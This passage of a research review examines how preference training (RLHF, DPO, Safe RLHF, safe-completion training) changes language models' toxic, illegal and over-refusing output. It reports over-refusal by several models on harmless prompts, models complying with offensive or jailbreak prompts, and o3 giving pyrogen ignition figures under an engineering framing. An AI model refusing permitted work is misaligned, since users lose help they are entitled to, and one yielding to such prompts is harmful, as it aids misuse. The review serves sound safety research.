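The training settings may also partly explain why the changes are spread thinly. Yang and colleagues tuned a KL weight separately for each model to preserve its fluency, which would discourage larger changes. They suggest that keeping a model's other abilities intact may require the changes to be shallow.

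### From artificial pairs to chat models

Neither paper studied a large chat model trained on real human preferences. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and all were base models that continued a piece of text. A chatbot usually has to recognize a request and decide how to answer it. Training a model to decline to explain how to forge a signature may change the network in quite different ways from training it to replace a swear word with "work".

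The training data also isolated toxicity unusually well. PPLM produced the toxic continuations by pushing GPT-2 along the probe's direction, so the rejected texts were toxic in almost exactly the sense the probe measures. Human comparisons also reflect length, accuracy and tone, and in Anthropic's harmlessness data even the preferred answer was often harmful. DPO on such data would presumably change much more than toxicity, and the changes might be harder to find with a single probe.

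### Later evidence

In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs and internal states of more than 20 models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families. They found that models strongly encode how toxic a text is, especially in their lower layers, and that models which encode the toxicity of the prompt more strongly tend to write less toxic text. This may be because a model has to recognize toxic text in order to avoid producing it.

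*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) examined what happens to this information during training. In a model with 1 billion parameters, DPO on pairs chosen with an ordinary toxicity classifier made an existing probe much less accurate. But a new probe, fitted after training, could again detect toxicity well, so the information was still present in a simple form that the old probe no longer matched. This is a reason for some caution about the measurements by Yang and colleagues, who used a probe fitted before DPO to assess neurons after it.

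Independent work supports the finding that DPO's changes are small and scattered. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 and Gemma models on Lee and colleagues' pairs. On a sample toxic text, DPO had slightly changed the internal states across many layers and tokens, including harmless tokens. Their own method trains a model until a small classifier can no longer distinguish its internal states on toxic text from those on civil text. It also made models less toxic, but through larger changes, mostly in the later layers and at the toxic words.

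Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also found that DPO changed activations most in the neurons that point most strongly towards or away from toxicity. They measured only the size of each change. Yang and colleagues counted increases and decreases with opposite signs, so the two could cancel out, and found practically no correlation between a neuron's alignment with the probe and the change in its activation. Both results can be true if strongly aligned neurons change more but not consistently in one direction.

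Much less is known about RLHF. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, DPO and four other methods on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The study used general preference data and measured how well a linear probe could tell preferred answers from rejected ones. DPO made the two harder to tell apart in Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, while PPO had little effect. The findings about DPO may therefore not carry over to models trained with PPO.

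But these models had already been through instruction training, and neither method changed their scores on a general test of answer quality by much. PPO may have left their internal states unchanged only because they had little left to learn. A better comparison would train copies of the same toxic base model with each method until their output was equally civil, then compare their internal states. Models with equally safe output can still differ internally, as a separate team, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), found in *DANGERLENS* when they gave models with different histories the same supervised safety training.

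## How much toxic and illegal content the training prevents

Preference training can sharply reduce how often a model produces abuse or helps with crime, but only if the comparisons reward responses that avoid both. OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT show the limits of comparisons that mainly reward doing what the user asks.

### InstructGPT did what the prompt asked

Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT 5,000 sentence openings from Gehman and colleagues' collection. They ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be "polite, respectful, and unbiased", and with one to use "maximally biased and offensive language". These are the average Perspective API scores for the largest models:

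| Instruction | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

The sample contained an unusually large share of toxic openings, so the scores are higher than they would be on the standard test. Contractors also rated the models' continuations of 1,729 openings, both with the respectful instruction and with no instruction. Their ratings matched the classifier's results: InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 with the respectful instruction and about equally toxic with no instruction. Only the classifier was used to measure toxicity under the offensive instruction.

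Asking GPT-3 to be respectful had little effect, because a base model treats an instruction as more text to continue. InstructGPT's toxicity score fell by 16% when it was asked to be respectful and rose by 71% when it was asked to be offensive. OpenAI's labelers had rewarded answers that did what the prompt asked, so the model became more responsive to both kinds of request. When the prompt was only half of an abusive sentence, with no instruction, the natural continuation was more abuse.

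Reinforcement learning caused most of the compliance with offensive requests. The model that had only imitated contractors' examples had a toxicity score of 0.256 under the offensive instruction, lower than GPT-3's. Contractors also rated that model the least toxic of the three, but they liked its continuations least, and those continuations fitted the openings worst. The team suspected that many were very short or garbled, which can lower a toxicity score.

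### After OpenAI rewarded refusals

Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that the same training could teach a model to refuse some instructions. OpenAI did this with GPT-4, using the rubric-based classifier to reward the model for refusing harmful requests. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4 continued Gehman and colleagues' prompts with toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. It was also 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content, and it followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm.

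According to the GPT-4 Technical Report, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. This is a relative reduction, so the rate could have fallen from 50% to 9% or from 5% to 0.9%. Rewarding refusals probably explains much of the reduction, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because GPT-3.5 had already been through RLHF and GPT-4 also had a new and more capable base model.

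Prompts could still get GPT-4 to produce toxic text. *DecodingTrust* found it more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but more vulnerable to prompts designed to mislead it, possibly because it followed misleading instructions more precisely. InstructGPT showed much the same pattern.

### General preference data may not reduce toxicity

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four open models to see what each stage of training contributes. Three were Pythia research models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the fourth was Meta's Llama 7B. They trained the models on about 100,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness collection.

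The team first fine-tuned each model to imitate the preferred answers. They then trained one copy of each fine-tuned model with PPO and another with DPO. For PPO, they used an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters, which picked the preferred answer in 69% of held-out pairs.

They then measured every version's expected maximum toxicity on about 1,200 "challenge" prompts and 1,200 non-toxic ones, with five continuations per prompt. Toxicity rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning and fell again after PPO or DPO. The net change was negligible and probably within the margin of error. The pattern was the same whether the model had standing instructions to respect human morals or to be rude.

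The training data explain this fairly well. The Perspective API gave toxicity scores above 0.5 to 5.7% of the preferred answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the preferred answers, so the models imitated some toxic text. PPO and DPO learn from the contrast between answers, but the contrast in toxicity was weak. Pairs that favored a civil answer over a toxic one outnumbered the reverse by only 2.9% of the dataset. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, where the two answers in each pair differed in toxicity by design, DPO more than halved GPT-2's toxicity.

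The same training runs changed other behavior, so too little training alone does not explain the lack of effect on toxicity. The untrained models failed to identify morally wrong actions as wrong 56.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. But the models also became more than twice as likely to agree with stereotyped statements about groups of people, mostly because of supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned from the helpfulness data to agree with users.

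The toxicity result is sensitive to training details. In the first version of their paper, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) found that PPO made the larger Pythia models more toxic. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's score on toxic prompts was 0.506 before training, 0.541 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.597 after PPO and 0.497 after DPO. In the later version, which used the same model and source of preference data, PPO no longer increased toxicity. Neither version is a good basis for ranking PPO against DPO. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models, but commercial developers usually add safety-specific data, which could easily change the outcome.

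### Base models and their chat versions

Developers of open models often release a base version and an "instruct" version trained to follow requests. Zhang and colleagues compared such pairs in January 2026. Their toxicity probabilities were:

| Model | Non-toxic prompts: base, instruct | Toxic prompts: base, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3%, 2.6% | 98.8%, 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.7%, 4.7% | 99.5%, 79.3% |

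The instruct versions cut the figure by roughly 80% to 90% on non-toxic prompts, but they still often produced toxic text when given toxic prompts. In one case, a model completed an insult and then added that it couldn't engage with that kind of language.

The improvement on toxic prompts may be larger than it looks. If the figures give the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, and each try carries the same independent risk, then about 16% of the base Llama model's individual continuations would be toxic, compared with about 4% of the instruct version's.

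Instruction tuning includes supervised fine-tuning as well as any preference training, so these figures show the combined effect of both. They also come from a sentence-completion test, which is weak evidence of whether a chatbot would help someone commit fraud.

### Rates in recent system cards

The most detailed public figures on how often models help with crime come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. An automatic grader usually checks whether each answer breaks the developer's content policy, as OpenAI explains in the card for GPT-4.5.

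OpenAI's older standard test became too easy. In 2025, ChatGPT agent scored a perfect 1.000 on hate in that test. On a harder test, the agent gave acceptable answers to 92.6% of prompts involving non-violent hate and 80.3% of those involving threatening harassment. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said that the standard test no longer gave a useful signal and that it would soon stop publishing the results.

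The harder test uses conversations based on difficult cases from real use. The latest category scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model that OpenAI released in July 2026, come from an August update. Converted from the scores that OpenAI published, the shares of disallowed answers are:

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.0% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
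| Extremism | 5.7% | 5.7% | 9.4% |
| Violent illegal acts | 9.9% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Non-violent illegal acts | 6.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Self-harm | 15.4% | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Gore | 18.8% | 17.3% | 23.5% |
| Sexual content | 11.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.8% | 6.1% | 7.8% |

The clearest improvement is on non-violent illegal acts, where failures fell from about one in 15 to one in 300. Gore is the weakest category, though many adults might want that content.

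Small differences in the table mean little because the tests appear to be small. The published hate scores of 1.000, 0.982 and 0.965 match zero, one and two failures in a test of 57 conversations, and the extremism scores fit a test of 53. If those are the real sizes, GPT-5.6 Sol gave one disallowed answer about hate, and its apparent decline on extremism since June is a difference of two failures. With one failure in 57, the true failure rate on such prompts could be as high as 9%.

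These figures also don't estimate how often ordinary users see disallowed answers, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its models were handling badly. In *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that rates in real use matter more than scores on hard prompts. Mowshowitz read OpenAI's figures for real traffic as showing that GPT-5.6 Sol was similar to GPT-5.5 or slightly better, except that it produced more sexual and gory text.

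Newer models are sometimes less safe in some categories. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that the rate of disallowed answers had risen from 10.3% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 19.8% for GPT-5.2 Instant in the hate category, and from 16.4% to 23.0% in the harassment category. OpenAI changes its prompts, graders and policies between system cards, so GPT-5.3 Instant's 0% for hate does not show that the company solved the problem within months.

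OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as on par with GPT-5.6 Sol or better across all its safety evaluations. The largest gains were against jailbreaks:

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
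| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI had other models write prompts that would defeat its earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so GPT-6 Astra did not simply memorize the attacks.

Anthropic reports a similar measure. *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a harmless-answer rate of 97.84% on requests that violate Anthropic's policies. That was 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6's rate, so the failure rate rose from about 0.8% to 2.2%. Anthropic uses its own prompts and policies, so comparing these figures with OpenAI's wouldn't establish whose models are safer.

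### How much credit belongs to preference training

A commercial chatbot has several layers of protection. OpenAI lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen conversations, and later detection of misuse. If a user doesn't get instructions for a crime, any of these layers may be the reason.

OpenAI tests its models for disallowed content without the outside safeguards, so the scores measure the model alone, but they still reflect everything that went into making it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits changes ranging from the mix of original training data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. It also trained the model to resist automated attacks and to reason about OpenAI's content policies before answering. Some of this work used reinforcement learning, but not necessarily from human comparisons.

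Measuring how much of the reduction in toxic and illegal content comes from RLHF or DPO would require testing the same model with and without that stage, as Li and colleagues did for small models. A system card that compares two finished models can't isolate that stage's effect.

The automatic grader also makes errors, which matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose a model gives disallowed answers 1% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers. The reported rate would be 0.9% + 0.99%, or about 1.9%, nearly double the true rate.

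Applying several policies at once is particularly hard. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger of two open classifiers matched the reference labels on every policy in only 46.3% of cases. This standard is demanding, because a classifier that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score about the same if its errors were independent. OpenAI's graders for system cards may also be better than these open models.

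### What a toxicity score can miss

Most of the academic results above depend on the Perspective API. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the API, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. The paper concludes that the API was never fit for the central role it acquired.

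Google's Jigsaw unit, which runs the service, retrained the classifier without giving researchers fixed versions to use. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study that rescored Gehman and colleagues' prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, which cut the number labeled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on HELM, a widely used benchmark. A shift as large as that 49% drop could explain much of the gap between the two published toxicity rates for GPT-3 on non-toxic prompts. Even comparisons within one paper are reliable only if the researchers scored all the models at about the same time.

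The numbers are also hard to interpret because the meaning of a score depends on how common toxic texts are. Jigsaw normalized the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. There, a perfectly calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is toxic. If 5% of texts are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of even, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of 32%. Calling a score of 0.9 "very likely toxic" is therefore reasonable for provocative test prompts but not for ordinary conversation.

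The classifier scores text without information about who is speaking or why. Jigsaw's own early tests found that it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it too readily flagged African-American English, slurs reclaimed by the groups they target, and replies that argue against hate. It also missed hatred expressed without obvious slurs. In one test, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. Hartmann and colleagues say that outsiders can't trace the causes because Jigsaw did not document in enough detail who labeled the training data or what instructions they followed.

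These errors could make preference training look more effective than it is. A model would get a lower toxicity score if it learned to avoid mentioning gay people, stop writing in African-American English, or express contempt politely, even if its text became no less hostile. The service also read only the first 501 characters of a text, which is enough for the short continuations in the standard test but not for a long chatbot answer that turns abusive near the end.

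Using one classifier throughout the process makes such errors harder to notice. If developers use Perspective to filter training text, choose preferred answers, and test the model, the model will produce less of any dialect that Perspective wrongly penalizes, and its final score will improve. The human ratings of InstructGPT are valuable because they provided a separate check on two of its three results.

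These faults in the classifier could distort the size of a large difference, such as the fall from 20.3% to 2.6% for Llama 3.1 on non-toxic prompts, but probably couldn't create all of it. The classifier is much less suited to judging differences of a few percentage points, or whether a model treats minorities fairly.

### The end of the Perspective API

Jigsaw will shut down the Perspective API on December 31, 2026. After that, researchers won't be able to use the original tool to repeat the toxicity measurements by Ouyang, Li, Zhang and their colleagues. OpenAI measures disallowed content with its own graders, so the closure doesn't affect its figures in the same way.

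Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use those texts to compare a new classifier with Perspective, but the archive won't include scores for what future models write. The group has also asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and labeling guidelines.

The existing replacements also have problems. Detoxify, which Yang and colleagues used in their DPO experiments, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages instead of eighteen. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the speaker's intent. OpenAI's free moderation service is also a closed product, and the company can change the underlying model without renaming it. Open classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard can apply a written definition of harm, but their results then depend on how each researcher words the definition.

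For new studies, Hartmann and colleagues recommend using human labels where possible and reporting them alongside results from a fixed version of an open classifier. This would cost more than using a free online service, but it would let other researchers rerun the classifier years later and compare its results with the human labels.

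## The cost in helpfulness and the methods that reduce it

A model that refused every request would be harmless but useless. Training for harmlessness can push a model partway there by making it refuse some harmless requests, as DPO did in Cherednichenko and Klypa's tests. Most attempts to reduce this over-refusal change what the training rewards.

### Why refusing is the easy answer

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a request is harmful, because the most useful answer to someone planning a burglary is also the most dangerous one. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic saw this conflict in their reward models. A model trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, which means it systematically preferred the more harmful one. Similarly, a model trained mainly on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the more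 helpful answer. Reward models trained on both kinds of comparison did much better, especially the larger ones.

The policy was harder to fix because refusing was easier to learn than being helpful. A bare refusal was enough to score well on a harmful prompt, while being helpful takes far more knowledge and skill. The team expected the resulting model to be very hard to provoke but not very helpful.

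The habit spreads to harmless prompts when the policy can't tell them from harmful ones. Suppose one reward model covers both aims and gives these invented scores:

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Policy answers | −4 | 1 |
| Policy refuses | 1 | 0 |

If a share *p* of similar-looking prompts is harmful, refusing earns *p* on average, and answering earns (1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 1 − 5*p*. Refusing is better whenever *p* is above 1/6.

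"How do I kill a Linux process?" is a routine question about stopping a program, but a policy that relies on the word "kill" will refuse to answer it if most of the training prompts containing that word are about violence. If the policy instead uses the meaning of the whole question, it can answer this one, refuse the violent ones and receive the full score every time.

Anthropic partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. The team wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains what is wrong with a harmful request and tries to talk the user out of it, but the harmlessness data contained few examples of that behavior.

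### Safe RLHF: a separate score for harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) treated helpfulness and harmlessness separately from the start. Workers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it as safe or unsafe. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For the question "How to become a serial killer", a complete and well-organized answer ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness.

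A worker who gives one overall verdict has to weigh helpfulness against safety, and people weigh them differently. Workers agreed with one another 61.7% of the time when they gave a single verdict. When they judged the two separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model, c, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Its loss for each pair is:

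loss = −log σ( c(more harmful) − c(less harmful) ) − log σ( s₁ × c(more harmful) ) − log σ( s₂ × c(less harmful) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the safety labels of the two answers, +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. The first term is the usual comparison loss, which can't show whether both answers are acceptable. The other terms push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

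Suppose the cost model gives the two answers scores of 3 and 1. If workers marked both as unsafe, the last term is only 0.31. If they marked the second answer as safe, the term is 1.31, and training lowers that answer's score.

Once zero has a meaning, training can treat harm as a limit. The policy maximizes average reward on condition that:

average cost + d ≤ 0

The team set the safety margin d to 0 in the first round of training and 3 in later rounds. They limited the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every answer has a cost below zero, as it ideally would. The average can meet the limit even when some answers are bad. For example, nine answers with a cost of −3 and one with a cost of 20 average −0.7, which satisfies a limit of zero.

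### A penalty that adjusts itself

To enforce the limit, Safe RLHF gives each answer a combined score of reward − λ × cost, alongside the usual KL penalty. The number λ is called a Lagrange multiplier and acts as a price on harm. During training, software keeps a running average of the cost and updates the multiplier:

new log λ = log λ + α × λ × (average cost + d)

The constant α controls the size of the step. With α = 0.1, d = 0 and a starting multiplier λ of 1, log λ starts at 0. If the average cost is 2, it violates the limit, and log λ rises to 0.2, which makes λ 1.22. If the larger multiplier then brings the average cost down to −0.5, the next update changes log λ by 0.1 × 1.22 × (−0.5) = −0.06, so λ falls to 1.15.

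The table shows how this affects two possible answers to a harmful request. The detailed answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 1.5, and the safe alternative has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1.2.

| | λ | Detailed answer | Safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.20 |
| After the first update | 1.22 | 2.17 | 2.47 |
| After the second update | 1.15 | 2.28 | 2.38 |

At the start, training favors the detailed answer. After the first update, it favors the safe alternative, and after the second it still does, but by less. The penalty for harm keeps falling as long as the policy stays within the limit, so training puts less pressure on the policy to give up helpfulness for extra safety.

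Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, an early open model that follows instructions, and ran the whole process three times. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model and added the prompts that exposed new weaknesses. On the team's test prompts, workers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's.

People also judged the final model to be more helpful than Alpaca. Its Elo score, a type of rating borrowed from chess, was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer its answers to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

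The team also tried seven fixed weights for harm, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. When GPT-4 judged the results, even the middle weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the moving multiplier.

These are large gains, though Alpaca was a weak model with much room to improve on both aims. The team also reported no separate rate of over-refusal, so the results are better evidence about sensitive requests than about harmless ones that only look sensitive. A refusal could also contain harmful advice. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model declined, suggested a small concealed knife, and then declined again.

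### Checking the limit before release

Safe RLHF gives no assurance that the finished model will stay within its limit on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final exam. During training, they make the constraint stricter by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. They then test the model on held-out prompts and calculate an upper bound:

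upper bound = average cost + t × (standard deviation / √number of answers)

The factor t comes from Student's t-test and depends on the confidence the developer wants. Suppose the average cost is −0.3, the standard deviation is 4, and the developer wants 95% confidence that the true average is below zero. With 1,000 answers, the upper bound is −0.09 and the model passes. With 100 answers, it is 0.36 and the algorithm returns no model. The developer might then collect more test prompts or keep using the old model.

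In experiments on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method produced safe models with high probability. "Safe" here means that the average cost, as measured by the cost model, is within the limit on prompts like those in the test. Even with this guarantee, a model may occasionally give a terrible answer or cause a kind of harm that the cost model misses.

### Constrained DPO and SafeDPO

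Both methods above rely on reinforcement learning. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) replaces it with repeated runs of DPO. The method still trains a reward model and a cost model, but uses them to relabel an existing set of answer pairs.

For a given λ, each answer's score is its reward minus λ times its cost, and the gap between two scores sets the probability that either one gets the "preferred" label. Suppose answer A has a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, while answer B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1:

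| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Probability that B gets the "preferred" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 12% |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 50% |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 95% |

The team then trains a policy on the new labels with ordinary DPO and estimates the policy's average cost. They raise λ if the cost is above the limit, lower λ if it is below, and repeat the process.

They tested the method on Llama 2 7B with 2,000 prompts and five answers to each, which a reward model and a cost model scored:

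| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Plain DPO gave the most helpful answers and the most harmful ones. Liu and colleagues consider λ = 0.4 the best setting because it has the highest reward among the versions whose average cost meets the limit of zero. This is a lenient standard for safety, because the costs of individual answers varied widely around the average. If they were roughly normally distributed, nearly half would still be above zero. Setting λ = 1 looks much more useful in practice. The comparison with Safe RLHF is also uneven, because that model was built on Alpaca rather than Llama 2.

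SafeDPO, a 2025 method, also works without reward and cost models. It needs only a label marking each answer as safe or unsafe. If people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, SafeDPO reverses that preference before training with a slightly modified DPO loss. An extra setting increases the gap the loss requires between safe and unsafe answers. SafeDPO is simpler than constrained DPO and needs less compute, but its yes/no labels don't distinguish a mild insult from a bomb recipe.

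### Judging the answer instead of the request

Training a model to refuse harmful requests also requires it to guess what users intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example involving pyrogen, a material used in fireworks. Given a prompt written like an engineering exercise, OpenAI's o3 model worked out in full the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite the pyrogen from 25 metres away. It refused a prompt for the same information that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

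OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5 in August 2025, is called safe-completion training. The model first learns from examples to choose between answering fully, giving general help without operational details, and refusing with a reason and some alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, each answer to a safety-related prompt gets two scores between 0 and 1, which are multiplied:

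reward = helpfulness × safety

A serious violation of the content policy gets a safety score of 0, and a borderline one gets something in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting a lawful way to reach the user's goal. With invented scores, four answers to the pyrogen question might compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculations and a parts list | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
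| General advice with one risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General advice only | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

In Safe RLHF, a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty for a harmful answer. In GPT-5's training, nothing can make up for a safety score of 0, but a bare refusal receives very little reward. GPT-5's answer to the pyrogen question withheld the figures, referred the user to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

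OpenAI also rewrote its content policy on crime so that the test is whether an answer would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking instructions for wrongdoing. The model may therefore describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms. As an exception, it should refuse even general information if a user says they want to blow up a building.

To isolate the effect of the training, OpenAI made two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in how they learned safety. It also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, which had learned to refuse in the older way. Three to five people then judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, without seeing OpenAI's content policy:

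| Comparison | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

(The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties.)

The differences were larger when an automatic grader scored responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on ambiguous requests and 10 points safer on malicious ones. Its mistakes also tended to be less serious. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of its unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

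GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than safety training, so the two test models provide better evidence about the method. They show a similar gain in helpfulness and a smaller one in safety. On malicious requests, safe completions raised the test model's helpfulness by more than a point on a four-point scale. Much of that gain probably came from better refusals, because the grader scored only safe answers and the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and safety advice 2.

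### How often models over-refuse

Older tests of over-refusal had become too easy by 2025. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a harder one in *FalseReject*. They had one language model write harmless prompts that looked dangerous and another check whether the prompts were harmless. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model from a separate group refused it. Human annotators then selected about 1,100 prompts for the test.

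Among the 29 models tested, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of these prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5%. Size made no consistent difference. For example, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters complied more often (78.4%) than one with 405 billion (56.3%). These rates are much lower than users would see in ordinary conversation, because the test contains only prompts that a model had already gotten wrong. A high rate doesn't necessarily show good judgement, since a model that answers everything would get a perfect score.

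Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, avoid that last problem by changing the risk and keeping the task the same. Their test has 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. In one set, the model has to design a molecule that binds to a human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin that US law restricts. The team ran the test on 19 models in May 2026, with five attempts per prompt. These are the refusal rates for some of them:

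| Model | Harmless target | Borderline target | Dual-use target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Kimi refused almost everything and Llama almost nothing, so neither model's refusals depended much on the risk. Grok distinguished best between harmless and dual-use targets. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, and Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless ones, so Claude became worse at making this distinction.

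The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so it isn't obvious that a model should refuse them. The team therefore wrote 15 more prompts that openly asked for help making something more harmful. Grok refused these every time and Gemini 96% of the time, although each had refused fewer than 4% of requests about harmless proteins. Llama refused the openly harmful prompts only 1.3% of the time. The Gemini and Grok results show that a model can reliably refuse clearly harmful requests in this field without refusing many harmless ones.

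The developer's country did not predict refusals, but the test included too few models to rule out a moderate effect. Refusals on political subjects may follow a different pattern. The results predate GPT-6 Astra and other recent models, so they are weak evidence of which company's current model refuses too much.

### The trouble with stock openings

A typical refusal has a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested which part causes over-refusal. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals, and changed only the wording of the refusals. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results on two sets of harmless prompts and two sets of harmful ones were:

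| Refusals in the training data | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock statement and reason | 39%, 41% | 2%, 2% |
| Stock statement only | 48%, 44% | 3%, 2% |
| Reason only | 71%, 60% | 2%, 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80%, 72% | 4%, 5% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 44%, 46% | 2%, 4% |

Removing the stock statement from the training data greatly reduced over-refusal and only slightly increased compliance with harmful requests. A model trained with the statement declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. A model trained without it explained how, and still warned against blowing up a house.

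The phrase in the last row, "Thank you for asking!", is not a refusal, yet it caused nearly as much over-refusal as the stock statement. This suggests that repeating the same statement matters at least as much as its meaning. Consistent with this, using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised the share of harmless prompts answered to 55% on both sets.

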